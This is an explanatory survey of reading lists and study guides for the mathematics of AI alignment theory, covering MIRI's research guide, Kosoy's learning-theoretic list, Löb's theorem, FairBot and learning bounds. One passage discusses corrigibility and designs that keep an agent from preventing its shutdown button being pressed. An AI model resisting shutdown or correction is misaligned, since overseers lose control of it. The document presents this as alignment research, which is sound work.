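# Reading lists and study guides for the mathematics of AI alignment theory

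## What the lists are and which mathematics they cover

AI alignment is the problem of building artificial intelligence systems that reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. Much alignment research consists of experiments on existing systems. Researchers in alignment theory instead use mathematics to try to define precisely what an agent, a goal or a concept is, and to prove how a system that fits the definitions would behave. Since 2013 several of them have published lists of the courses, textbooks and papers that they think a newcomer should study. The lists differ a good deal in which mathematics they cover and how deeply the reader should study it.

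Louie Helm wrote the earliest of the main lists, *Course recommendations for Friendliness researchers* (the 2013 course list), with help from interns at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). "Friendliness" was then the term for what people now call alignment. Helm addressed practical questions, such as whether to study continuous or discrete mathematics, and whether topology or ring theory was worth learning. In the discussion under the list, a colleague of his explained why mathematics mattered more than software. The colleague said that most of the open problems were still philosophical, and that researchers had to turn them into mathematical problems and then solve those, which would probably require new mathematics, while clever programming might come later.

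Alignment theory has no standard degree, so its students need reading lists to do what a degree course does for chemistry students. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, arranged part of his *Study Guide* as the syllabus of an "(imaginary)" degree in alignment and agent foundations. He remarked that researchers give "wildly different" advice on how to enter the field, and that each tends to recommend the route they took. He said his own guide largely reflects his path, and he recommends it to people who want to do his kind of research. The same caution applies to the other lists.

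Universities have begun to offer single courses. "Mathematics for AI Safety", a Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course at the Fields Institute in Toronto, runs from September to December 2026 with places for 60 students. Its ten weeks of topics range from scaling laws to attacks on chatbots, with one week on agency and decision theory. The institute also points students to lecture notes from similar courses at Cornell and Harvard. The University of Florida says it is developing the "first interdisciplinary Master's program in AI Safety", a two-year degree that combines technical training with ethics and policy. Its subject matter differs considerably from the proofs that concern alignment theorists.

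The Iliad Intensive, a month-long, full-time course in London, is the closest thing to a taught programme in the theory. It is run by Iliad, an umbrella body for applied mathematics in alignment. In April 2026 Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants, looking mainly for mathematical expertise, usually a degree in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Students therefore start the course knowing much of the mathematics that the reading lists are meant to teach.

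### MIRI, LessWrong and the three research programmes

MIRI is a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000 under another name. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research* (the MIRI research guide), Soares described its work as closer to pure mathematics than to software engineering, because MIRI looked first for solutions in simplified settings. LessWrong is a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence that Yudkowsky started in 2009. Since 2019, MIRI has named LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum, as the main venue for public discussion of alignment problems. Wentworth's list and Vanessa Kosoy's are LessWrong posts, so some of the objections to them are in the comments.

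Agent foundations is the search for mathematical descriptions of systems that reason, make decisions and pursue goals, particularly agents that are part of the world they reason about. Soares illustrated the difficulty with a deterministic program that contains a deterministic agent. The agent will take exactly one of its available actions, so it is unclear what it means to ask what would happen if it took another, yet a theory of good choices seems to need an answer. The MIRI research guide was written for this research and starts with logic, computability and probability.

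Kosoy's reading list asks readers to study learning theory in depth. Her research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, aims to build a theory of aligned agents on the mathematics of learning and its performance guarantees. Her overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), describes a hypothetical protocol by which a system would reliably learn its user's values and act on them. She pursues the agenda at two research organisations, CORAL and ALTER, and as a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel.

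Natural abstraction is Wentworth's hypothesis that many different learners settle on the same high-level concepts because the world's structure favours them. Iliad explains in its course materials that this would matter for alignment because people value things like friends and forests, not arrangements of particles. Transferring human values to a machine therefore requires matching human concepts to the machine's, which is feasible only if the two sets roughly agree. Wentworth's guide covers a broad range of applied mathematics because he draws his models of agents from many fields.

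### The branches of mathematics

**Logic** studies which statements follow from which. First-order logic, the standard formal language of mathematics, has symbols for "and", "not", "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃), and fixed rules of proof. Take two sentences about whole numbers:

- ∀x ∃y (y > x): every number has some number above it.
- ∃y ∀x (y > x): some single number is above every number.

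The first statement is true and the second is false, though they differ only in the order of their opening symbols. The second form implies the first, because a single y that works for every x gives each x its y. The reverse fails for the whole numbers.

Provability logic adds a symbol, □, for "it is provable that", and researchers use it to study what formal systems can prove about themselves and each other. By Löb's theorem, written □(□P → P) → □P, a system that proves "if P is provable, then P is true" also proves P. A system can therefore prove that its own proofs of a statement are reliable only if it can prove the statement itself. MIRI's researchers encountered this limit when they asked how a machine could trust a successor that reasons by the same rules.

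**Computability theory** is the study of which problems a program can solve given unlimited time. Its best-known question is whether some program H could inspect any other program and correctly report whether that program ever stops. If H existed, we could write a program D that runs H on D's own text and then does the opposite of what H reports, looping forever if H reports that D stops and stopping if H reports that D loops forever. H would then be wrong about D, so H cannot exist. Mathematicians call this kind of argument diagonalisation, and Soares thought it basic to understanding what machines cannot do. Complexity theory, a related field, studies what programs can solve when time or memory is limited.

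**Probability theory** gives the rules for reasoning under uncertainty. Suppose that 10 people in 1,000 have a disease, and that a test detects 9 of the 10 but also gives a false alarm for 99 of the 990 healthy people. Only 9 of the 108 positive results are genuine, so someone who tests positive has a one in twelve chance of having the disease.

The standard theory assumes that a reasoner knows every consequence of what it knows, but real reasoners do not. Soares asked his readers to imagine a box containing a complex machine, with one chute where a ball enters and two where it might leave. Someone who does not know which machine is inside has ordinary uncertainty about where the ball will come out. Someone who knows every gear but lacks the time to work out the result has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the consequences of what one already knows, such as a digit of pi not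 yet computed.

**Measure theory** is the rigorous theory of size and integration on which modern probability theory is built. For example, it lets us find the chance that a number picked at random between 0 and 1, with no part of the range favoured, is a fraction (a ratio of two whole numbers). Counting does not help, because there are infinitely many fractions and infinitely many other numbers. Instead, we can list the fractions and cover the first with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, the third with one of length ε/8, and so on. Together the intervals cover a length of at most ε, and ε can be as small as we like, so the chance is zero, even though there are fractions in every part of the range.

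**Learning theory** is the mathematics of how much data or experience a learner needs to perform well with high probability. For example, suppose a learner has 1,000 possible rules for recognising spam, one of which is perfect, and discards any rule that misclassifies a labelled message. A rule that errs on more than 5% of messages survives m independent examples with probability below 0.95^m, so the chance that at least one such rule survives is below 1,000 × 0.95^m. This bound falls below 1% at m = 225. After 225 messages, there is therefore at least a 99% probability that every surviving rule errs on at most 5% of messages, provided that future messages come from the same source.

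*Announcement Learning Theory Online Course*, by Gergely and Kōshin, offered a six-week course for people with the proficiency of a university mathematics major. One of its topics was sample complexity, the number of examples a learner needs. When a learner acts as well as observes, theorists usually measure its regret, which is the reward it loses over a period compared with the best policy in a reference class. For example, if one slot machine pays 60 pence a pull on average and another pays 50, each pull of the worse machine adds 10 pence of regret. Theorists want to know how slowly total regret can grow for a gambler who does not know at first which machine pays more.

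### Courses, textbooks, papers and problem sets

Helm's list consisted mainly of courses. He and the interns picked classes from the catalogues of four leading universities, then added online courses and textbooks for people who could not attend. This kind of list suits a student choosing next term's classes. Leike wrote *AI safety syllabus* for similar readers, undergraduates in mathematics and computer science who were planning their degrees. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which hosts the syllabus, now refers visitors to newer material.

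Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* mostly lists textbooks by subject and names the chapters that matter, with research papers in the later parts. She had been sending it privately to a growing number of people who asked for a reading list. She delayed publishing it out of what she called perfectionism, because she had not read every book cover to cover and suspected that better sources existed for some topics. When she posted it, she invited readers to suggest replacements. Her *Video lectures on the learning-theoretic agenda*, recorded while she was teaching in the MATS mentoring programme, accompany the list.

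Soares also began with textbooks by subject, but most of his guide lists papers in sequence under each research problem. He did not intend anyone to read it from end to end, and told readers to learn the basics, choose one problem that interested them and study it in depth. This arrangement brings readers to open questions sooner than textbooks do, but it goes out of date when the problems do. The *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials*, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives each entry a priority number, and readers set a threshold for each category.

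In 2019 MIRI began recommending "Fixed Point Exercises", a problem set by its researcher Scott Garrabrant, to people who wanted something specific to work on. A fixed point of a function is an input that the function leaves unchanged, as 1 is for squaring. Theorems about when such points exist appear throughout mathematics, and Garrabrant advised people who wanted to study agent foundations to learn enough to understand all of them. The Iliad materials include exercises, solutions, lecture notes and coding problems.

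The table gives the main lists in order of date. Wentworth's guide is dated 6 November 2021 on GreaterWrong (2021), an alternative interface to LessWrong.

| List | Author | Date | Form | Intended reader | Last known revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 course list | Louie Helm | 2013 | University courses, online courses, textbooks | Future MIRI researchers | None known; the MIRI research guide replaced it in 2014 |
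| MIRI research guide | Nate Soares | November 2014 | Textbooks by subject, then papers by research problem | Students who hope to join MIRI; professionals from other fields | June 2022 |
| *Study Guide* | John Wentworth | 6 November 2021 | Courses, lectures and textbooks by subject, with advice on how to study | Students who hope to work on agency and alignment | None stated |
| *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* | Vanessa Kosoy | 9 November 2023 | Textbooks with chapters, then papers | People who want to understand the agenda or contribute to it | No date; after October 2024 Kosoy called it "more or less up-to-date" |
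| Iliad Intensive materials | About 20 contributors | 2026 | Lecture notes, exercises with solutions, coding problems | People with strong backgrounds in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science | First release; Iliad plans to keep revising it |

### Points in dispute

Kosoy and Wentworth recommend such different approaches to probability that a student with one free year could not easily follow both. Kosoy lists a textbook by Rick Durrett that is based on measure theory. Wentworth knows of no substitute for E. T. Jaynes's *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, which treats probability as an extension of logic, and he advises most readers to skip the core courses in analysis, the field that includes measure theory.

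It is also unclear how long a list stays useful. When MIRI announced its research guide, it promised regular updates as new lines of research opened. By June 2022, the guide opened with a notice that it had changed only slightly since 2015 and that newcomers should start elsewhere. The mathematics in it may or may not have aged as fast as the research problems.

The hardest question to settle is how much the lists help the people who use them, because someone who works through many graduate textbooks alone and later does research might have done the research anyway. Soares asked his readers not to "grind away for the sake of grinding away", and Wentworth warned that his pace of study was "definitely not for everyone".

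## MIRI's case for starting with logic, computability and probability

Soares wrote the MIRI research guide for students who would have to turn vague problems into mathematics before anyone could solve them. The last version opens with basic subjects, then lists six research problems with papers on each, optional "other tools", and three books on MIRI's mission. Soares let readers take the basics in any order and encouraged them to alternate between textbooks and research.

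### The basics

There are seven basic subjects, and Soares recommended one book for most of them:

- Set theory: Paul Halmos, *Naive Set Theory*.
- Computability and logic: George Boolos and co-authors, *Computability and Logic*, chapters 1–18.
- Probability: Jaynes, *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, chapters 1–4.
- Probabilistic inference: Judea Pearl, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, chapters 1–5.
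- Statistics: Larry Wasserman, *All of Statistics*.
- Machine learning: Andrew Ng's online course for practice, and *Understanding Machine Learning*, by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, for theory.
- Artificial intelligence: Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*.

Soares gave weaker reasons for the subjects towards the end of the list. He thought that all of MIRI's research areas required some computation, logic and probability, and that set theory was a good place to start because the other books and papers use its language. Statistics would help mainly with a second MIRI agenda, on machine learning, which the guide does not cover. Knowing about modern AI would put the theoretical work in context.

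He wanted "some fluency" in the basics, and Halmos's short book suits that aim. David wrote in *Book Review* that it makes readers productive with sets without addressing the deeper formal and philosophical questions.

Soares added one theorem that he considered important in every research area. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy a few consistency axioms, we can give each outcome a number, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Suppose an agent is indifferent between £40 for certain and a fair coin toss for £100 or nothing. If we set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of £100 at 1, then £40 must have a utility of ½. In the discussion under the first version of the guide, Soares put the chance that this framework would prove inadequate at about 15%, partly because he did not yet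 have a formal account of an agent that accepts correction.

### Six research problems

Researchers on *realistic world-models* ask how a program could learn about a universe that contains the program itself. Ray Solomonoff had already described an ideal predictor for the easier case in which the predictor is outside the world it observes. It considers every program that could have produced the observations so far, gives a program of n bits a weight of about 2⁻ⁿ, and predicts by weighted vote. No computer can run this method exactly, because that would require solving the halting problem. Solomonoff's predictor therefore cannot be part of any of the computable worlds it considers, so his theory does not cover a predictor inside the world. Readers need both computability theory and probability to understand this problem. Soares recommended introductions to Solomonoff's method and to AIXI,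 Marcus Hutter's extension of it to an agent that acts.

Specifying goals is also difficult. Soares asked readers to suppose that we care only about diamonds and are given a program that models the universe. We would have to find the carbon in the program before we could say how much diamond the modeled universe contained. Peter de Blanc's paper on the subject concerns agents whose theories change. An agent that starts with carbon atoms as a basic ingredient of physics may later learn that atoms consist of smaller particles, and its carbon detector may then find nothing. The agent needs a way to match its old idea of carbon to atoms with six protons.

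*Decision theory* includes the puzzle of the deterministic agent, which has to evaluate actions it will never take. In Soares's example, the agent outputs One, Two or Three and prefers the outcome Hi to Med and Med to Lo. It wrongly believes that Two leads to Hi, so it outputs Two and gets Med. Three would have led to Hi, but this program never outputs Three. To say what "would have" happened, we have to alter the program, and Soares knew of no satisfactory theory of how to do this. How we alter it matters most when the world also contains a copy of the agent, or a predictor that has studied its code, because we must then decide whether their behaviour changes too.

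For decision theory, Soares listed Martin Peterson's textbook on the field in general and Steven Tadelis's on game theory, though he had not read Tadelis himself. For provability logic, he recommended the first five chapters of Boolos's *The Logic of Provability*, with four more for enthusiasts. MIRI's simple multi-agent models relied heavily on provability logic because their agents act on what they can prove about one another.

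*Logical uncertainty* is the topic that relies most on probability theory, although the standard theory does not allow for it. Soares recommended chapters 1, 5, 6 and 9 of William Feller's textbook alongside Jaynes, followed by papers on how to assign probabilities to the sentences of a formal language. Haim Gaifman had studied this problem many years earlier, mostly assuming that anyone who knows which mathematical structure they are dealing with also knows everything that is true in it. Abram Demski's paper describes a starting set of probabilities that a program can approximate, and MIRI's researchers largely followed his approach.

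*Vingean reflection* is named after the writer Vernor Vinge, who observed that we cannot in general predict exactly what a more intelligent agent will do. MIRI wanted to know how a system could still be highly confident in a more intelligent successor. Löb's theorem limits how far a system can trust its own proofs, but too much trust can also make it fail. Suppose an agent must press a button on some day, and no day is better than another. If it trusts its future self completely, it can prove each day that it will press the button later, so it never does. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox.

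Soares recommended first-order logic for the problem of reasoning about a cleverer agent, with Herbert Enderton's *A Mathematical Introduction to Logic* as the textbook. Such reasoning almost certainly involves logical uncertainty, but MIRI had no working theory of that, and Soares considered formal proof the best available substitute. A good theory of logical uncertainty would weaken this case for first-order logic.

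*Corrigibility* is the property of cooperating with people who want to correct or shut down the system. Soares thought the subject was so new that a reader could catch up with "a paper or two", and he listed no textbook for it. Stuart Armstrong proposed making the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses its shutdown button. For example, if the agent expects a utility of 10 from its ordinary work and 2 from shutting down, its designers could add 8 to its utility whenever someone presses the button. The agent then gains nothing by preventing or causing the press. Soares pointed out that the designers would still have to specify what "shutting down" means.

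*Value learning* is the problem of how a system could learn what people want from incomplete evidence. If we train a system on scenes of happy people labelled "good" and scenes of sad people labelled "bad", it may conclude that we value smiling, human-shaped objects. The papers on this problem use utility theory to study a system that is unsure which of several utility functions is right. Suppose one candidate function gives options A and B utilities of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 3. If we add the two functions, B has the higher total. But multiplying the first function by 10 doesn't change the preferences it represents, and then A has the higher total. Researchers therefore need a principled way to put the candidates on a common scale.

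The "other tools" are discrete mathematics, linear algebra, type theory, category theory, topology, complexity theory and program verification. Soares included them because a deep understanding of almost any branch of mathematics tends to be useful in others. He did not think readers needed them to understand MIRI's active research.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

One result from the decision theory reading shows what a student can do with this preparation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. A player scores higher by defecting whatever the other does, yet both score lower if they both defect than if they both cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) considers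 players that are programs and can read each other's code.

Earlier researchers had proposed a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself. No defector can exploit this program, but in an example from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), a stray comment in one copy's code is enough to make the other defect. A program could instead run its opponent's code to see what it does, but if both players try this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

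FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of the whole numbers. Peano arithmetic can express statements about programs because we can encode each program as a number.

Let p be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's definition, p is true exactly when p is provable, which is written p ↔ □p. This equivalence allows p to be either true and provable or false and unprovable. Löb's theorem rules out the second case, because a system that proves □p → p also proves p, so FairBot cooperates with itself.

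FairBot's definition gives □p → p, so Peano arithmetic proves p. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, so both cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev.

Löb's theorem can seem to derive its conclusion from too weak an assumption, but its proof is short and relies on three facts about provability in any formal system S that includes Peano arithmetic. First, if S proves a statement, S also proves that the statement is provable. Second, if an implication and its premise are both provable, so is its conclusion, and S can prove this. Third, S proves □a → □□a for every statement a, where □a means that a is provable in S. Now assume that S proves □p → p.

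1. By a result known as the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L that refers to its own provability, such that S proves L ↔ (□L → p).
2. It follows that S proves □L → □(□L → p), and therefore □L → (□□L → □p).
3. S also proves □L → □□L, so it proves □L → □p.
4. We assumed that S proves □p → p, so it proves □L → p.
5. By step 1, □L → p is equivalent to L, so S proves L.
6. Since S proves L, it proves □L, and by step 4 it proves p.

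The construction of L is a form of diagonalisation, the technique used to prove that the halting problem is undecidable. The chapters that Soares assigned from *Computability and Logic* go as far as the unprovability of consistency, whose proof uses the same tools.

The outcome also depends on what FairBot does when it finds no proof. A program could instead defect exactly when it can prove that its opponent defects. If q is the statement "this program defects against itself", then q ↔ □q, and by the same theorem two copies of the program defect.

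Two FairBots can cooperate without sharing any code. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". Their definitions give □A → B and □B → A. A proof of A ∧ B gives a proof of each part, so □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), and Löb's theorem yields A ∧ B. The two programs can use different programming languages and, within limits, different formal systems.

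If Peano arithmetic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. But it cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so forgoes the extra payoff from defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to correct this. Before cooperating, it also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

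PrudentBot searches for this additional proof in a stronger system, Peano arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano arithmetic is consistent. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, we have to show that Peano arithmetic contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so showing this would also show that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. If PrudentBot used Peano arithmetic for both proofs, it could not cooperate with itself, which would be hard to guess without having studied logic.

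Löb's theorem can also lead an agent to a bad choice. Suppose an agent can take either £5 or £10, and it takes the £5 only if it finds a proof that this would leave it better off. Let s be the statement "if the agent takes the £5 it gets £5, and if it takes the £10 it gets nothing". If s is provable, the agent takes the £5. That makes s true, because logicians count an "if" statement with a false condition as true. So □s → s. By Löb's theorem, s is then provable, and the agent takes the smaller sum.

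Soares listed a post by Slepnev on "spurious proofs" of this kind, and a partial remedy by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that he found somewhat unsatisfactory. The remedy uses a technique called "playing chicken with the universe". If the agent finds a proof that it will not take an action, it immediately takes that action, so a consistent system cannot contain such a proof.

FairBot as defined here can search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. Barasz and colleagues noted that a version with a large enough limit on proof length would also cooperate with itself, because Löb's theorem has bounded forms. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* develops one such form for agents with limited resources. Andrew Critch published a resource-bounded version of the theorem in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in 2019. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different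 Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) cites both Critch's article and the original FairBot paper. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) derives FairBot's cooperation from Löb's theorem.

These results apply to programs that can read each other's code and reason by formal proof. They are weaker evidence about agents that must guess each other's behaviour. Barasz and colleagues also ran into several obstacles when they tried to define the best possible agent of this type.

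### Why Soares put formal tools first

The best argument for this preparation is that MIRI's problems were still informal. When Soares posted the guide, he wrote that even with unlimited computing power and a solid understanding of intelligence, MIRI's researchers would not have known how to specify a system that would reliably benefit people. He compared them to Claude Shannon, who in 1950 described an algorithm that would play perfect chess given enough time. Shannon had to understand computation, but he did not need the programming tricks of his day. Building a machine that could beat Garry Kasparov took about another half-century and required practical knowledge. Soares expected alignment research to require such knowledge eventually, but thought that stage was still far off.

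On this view, a student who started with practical machine learning would become good at improving systems but would not be able to say precisely what a safe system is. Logic, computability and probability would help the student define one.

Soares accepted that theory often follows practice, and that researchers could probably learn something by building systems that work for reasons nobody understands. He thought that approach was imprudent for systems that might become superintelligent, and said it would be safer to have a theory of general intelligence first. His case depends partly on a judgement about risk, since someone who expected many chances to correct mistakes would have less reason to put theory first.

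A programmer trying to build a general AI in his spare time objected strongly to the order. He argued that a theory of safe AI is useless if its guarantees fail under the simplifications that every practical program makes, and he wanted a standard AI textbook among the basics. Another commenter recalled a fellow graduate student who wrote down axioms for some problems in field theory and derived many useful properties from them. The student's adviser then showed that only the trivial theory satisfied the axioms.

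Soares replied that knowledge of modern AI was an asset, but that readers did not need it to understand or contribute to MIRI's active research. He was probably right, since papers like the one on FairBot use no machine learning. But the objectors worried that MIRI might formalise the wrong problems, and more logic would not prevent that. Soares later included Russell and Norvig's textbook among the basics.

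In September 2021 Scott Garrabrant, who had worked at MIRI since 2015, summarised what he took to be the thinking behind the list in four principles:

1. People who want a philosophically solid, reductionist understanding of anything should probably start with mathematics, including theoretical computer science.
2. In a field that does not yet have an agreed framework, they should concentrate on breadth and foundations.
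3. If they want to understand minds, they should perhaps give a little more attention to algorithms and to the mathematics of knowledge and optimisation. For knowledge he named logic, probability, information theory and topology, and for optimisation machine learning, game theory, calculus and decision theory.
4. The books on the list are MIRI's best guess at the best textbook on each subject.

Garrabrant endorsed the first three as advice for people with the goals they describe. He had little to say about the fourth because he had read hardly any of the books, though he believed Soares had learned a lot of mathematics from many of them.

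These principles make a better case for learning mathematics broadly than for starting with logic. Garrabrant listed logic alongside topology and thought his reasoning led to much the same conclusion as "learn all fields of math". The guide emphasizes logic because of the problems MIRI was working on, several of which its researchers modelled with formal proofs. A student who wanted to work on different problems could accept all four principles and reasonably start with another field.

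### What the guide takes for granted

Soares assumed that readers of the guide already supported MIRI's mission, and he did not try to justify the six research problems in it. When he first posted it, he described his sketches of the problems as conclusions for people already willing to give MIRI a good deal of credit. He argued for the problems in a separate series of papers, which he summarised in *MIRI's technical agenda*, and then updated the guide to match. MIRI had also announced that the guide would not replace its report on the agenda. Readers unsure about the mission could turn to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and two books by Yudkowsky, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* and *Inadequate Equilibria*.

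A student could work through the whole guide without finding out whether proof is a good model of how one machine might trust another. Anyone who plans to spend a year or more on the mathematics would do well to read the arguments for working on these problems first.

Besides warning against grinding, Soares told readers to skip material they already knew, switch research problems if one didn't interest them, and replace or drop any textbook they disliked. Garrabrant advised people to talk to someone at MIRI before committing to a plan to study all the mathematics for two years and then ask for a job there. He recommended starting on the mathematics to people who would still want to understand how minds work if MIRI announced the next day that it was switching to work on global poverty.

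## Kosoy's case for depth in learning theory

The theorems about FairBot describe what a program can prove about another program whose code it can read. Kosoy wants theorems about what an agent will learn in a world it knows little about at first, and these need different mathematics. She came to alignment after a mathematics degree and a long career in software, mostly in computer vision. Although MIRI paid for some of her later research, her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* has no textbook on first-order logic or provability logic.

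The list begins with general mathematics and theoretical computer science, then moves through AI theory, agent foundations, the agenda itself and bonus material. Most of the textbooks are at graduate level. The list doesn't cover calculus, linear algebra or introductory proofs, so a reader needs much of a mathematics degree before starting. Kosoy shortens the work by naming the most important chapters, such as four in Oded Goldreich's *Computational Complexity* and one in *Elements of Information Theory* by Thomas Cover and Joy Thomas.

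### Why Kosoy wants theorems about learning

In a 2023 interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy said that debates about whether an AI design is safe end up as philosophical arguments with no solid ground. She wants to define mathematically what an aligned agent is, find an algorithm, and prove that the algorithm meets the definition. If a proof is out of reach, a well-supported conjecture would do. Cryptographers already work this way, relying on problems that nobody has proved to be hard but that have resisted every attempt so far.

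With a proof of this kind, the debate is about its assumptions. Kosoy pointed out in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that a provably secure protocol does not protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. Engineers would still have to check that the assumptions hold in their system, but they would at least know what to check.

She doubts that experiments alone can give the same confidence. A trend measured on today's systems may break later, or developers may switch to algorithms that behave differently, and without a theory nobody would predict the change. She compared this with climate science, where physicists know why carbon dioxide warms the planet and so can predict warming within a range. If they had only a correlation, people could argue about its cause indefinitely, and she thinks AI researchers are in that position. Developers can fix most faults by trial and error, but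 not a fault that kills everyone. Kosoy still wants experiments, but said that extra effort should go into theory because it has fallen behind.

Kosoy's theory is about learning because she believes that learning captures most of what we mean by thinking. An agent in an unknown environment has to build a model of it from data, so a claim that the agent is competent should be a theorem about what it learns, how fast, and under which assumptions. She proposes that an agent has learned a fact when its behaviour is optimal given that fact. She wants frequentist guarantees, which hold in every environment of a given kind. A guarantee that holds only on average over environments is not enough for her, because an agent that starts out almost certain of something false can act optimally by its own beliefs and still do badly in its actual environment.

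Learning theory is fairly directly connected to alignment because, if we expect a system to learn human values, we need to know that it will receive enough information to learn them in a practical amount of time.

However, the theory does not yet cover deep learning, the neural-network methods behind current AI systems. Kosoy told Petillo that nobody has a good mathematical account of why it works. Theorists can prove that some learning problems are infeasible even when a neural network could represent the right answer perfectly. Yet networks succeed at many real tasks, presumably because real data have structure that theorists have not yet described. A student who mastered every book on the list could still prove little about a large language model.

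Kosoy sees three ways her theory could still be useful. Theorists might come to understand deep learning well enough to join its theory with hers. Her work might lead to new algorithms that replace deep learning. Or engineers might design practical systems by analogy with simple ones they understand, as they did with deep Q-learning, a neural-network version of an older method that has a mathematical theory.

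All three would take time. MIRI had turned to outreach and policy because its leaders thought too little time remained to develop a theory, whereas Kosoy said in 2023 that AI capable of threatening human survival was probably still decades away. Someone who expects it much sooner has less reason to spend years on graduate textbooks. Kosoy replies that successful regulation would only gain time, and that theory is the best use of it. A reader who reviewed *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* on LessWrong argued that if AI systems take over alignment research, somebody still has to decide what they should work on. The reviewer thought Kosoy's problems were good candidates.

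### General mathematics

Kosoy does not give a reason for each entry, but the research directions in her overview of the agenda suggest what most of the general mathematics is for.

| Book | Chapters Kosoy stresses | Likely use in the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Goldreich, *Computational Complexity* | 1, 2, 5, 10 | Finding out which problems an agent could solve in a reasonable time |
| Hindley, *Lambda-Calculus and Combinators* | None named | Describing programs, so that an agent can have beliefs about them |
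| Comon and co-authors, *Tree Automata Techniques and Applications* | Mostly 1 | Simple hypotheses about what programs will output |
| Kreyszig, *Introductory Functional Analysis with Applications* | 1–4 | Treating sets of probability distributions as geometric objects |
| Durrett, *Probability: Theory and Examples* | 4–6 | Random processes that unfold over time |
| Cover and Thomas, *Elements of Information Theory* | 2 | Measuring how much an agent has to learn |
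| Karlin and Peres, *Game Theory, Alive* | None named | Guarantees for agents that interact with one another |
| Mac Lane, *Categories for the Working Mathematician* | Parts I, III, IV, VI | Building models of complicated environments from simple parts |

Complexity theory is first on the list, and the agenda depends heavily on it. Kosoy starts from AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which no computer can run because of the halting problem. Efficient methods exist for agents restricted to a small, simple family of environments, but such a family is too poor to describe the real world. Kosoy is looking for something in between, which she calls a "frugal universal prior". A prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with. This one would have to favour simple explanations, cover a wide range of phenomena, and let an agent learn efficiently.

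### Two guarantees from AI theory

The AI theory part includes *Understanding Machine Learning*, which Soares also recommended. Kosoy stresses the book's first part, which contains the basic results on sample size. The spam filter described earlier is one case of a general formula.

Let H be a class of |H| hypotheses, one of them correct, and suppose the learner again discards any that misclassifies an example. By the same reasoning as before, the chance that at least one hypothesis with an error rate above ε survives m independent examples is at most |H|(1 − ε)^m, which is no more than |H|e^(−εm). If we want this to be no more than δ, we can solve for m:

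m ≥ ln(|H|/δ)/ε

If there are 1,000 hypotheses, with δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, then ln(1,000/δ) is about 9.9. Dividing by ε gives about 99, so 100 examples are enough. With at least 95% probability, every hypothesis that fits all 100 examples errs on at most 10% of future cases.

The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, so a class of a million hypotheses needs just 169 examples. But classes of complicated hypotheses can be far larger. If specifying a hypothesis takes n bits, the class contains 2ⁿ hypotheses, and for a million bits the formula gives about 6.9 million examples. Kosoy told Petillo that more complex concepts take more data to learn, and that human values are very complicated. Formulas like this one would let researchers quantify that concern.

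The guarantee assumes that the class contains a correct hypothesis. If it doesn't, the learner may discard every hypothesis. The learner can instead look for the hypothesis with the fewest mistakes. A standard bound then requires 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples, or 2,120 with the same numbers, to get within 10 percentage points of the lowest error rate in the class, which may itself be high.

The formula also assumes that future cases come from the same source as the examples. *A blitz through classical statistical learning theory* (2021) calls the steps of machine learning "leaky" because low training error does not ensure good test results, and good test results do not ensure good real-world performance. The sample-size formula limits the gap between training and test results, but not the gap between test results and real-world performance. Kosoy is particularly concerned about the second gap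 because an AI system that could defend people against dangerous AI would have to make plans far beyond anything in its training data.

Finally, the formula covers the number of examples needed but not the computing time. No computer could check 2^1,000,000 hypotheses one by one, even with the 6.9 million examples available.

Kosoy recommends *Bandit Algorithms* by Tor Lattimore and Csaba Szepesvári for the theory of learners that act. In a bandit problem, a gambler plays K slot machines for T rounds. Each machine pays between 0 and 1 a round, with a fixed average that the gambler does not know. Good strategies keep total regret to the order of √(KT), whatever the averages are. With 10 machines and 10,000 rounds, √(KT) is about 316, or 0.03 a round.

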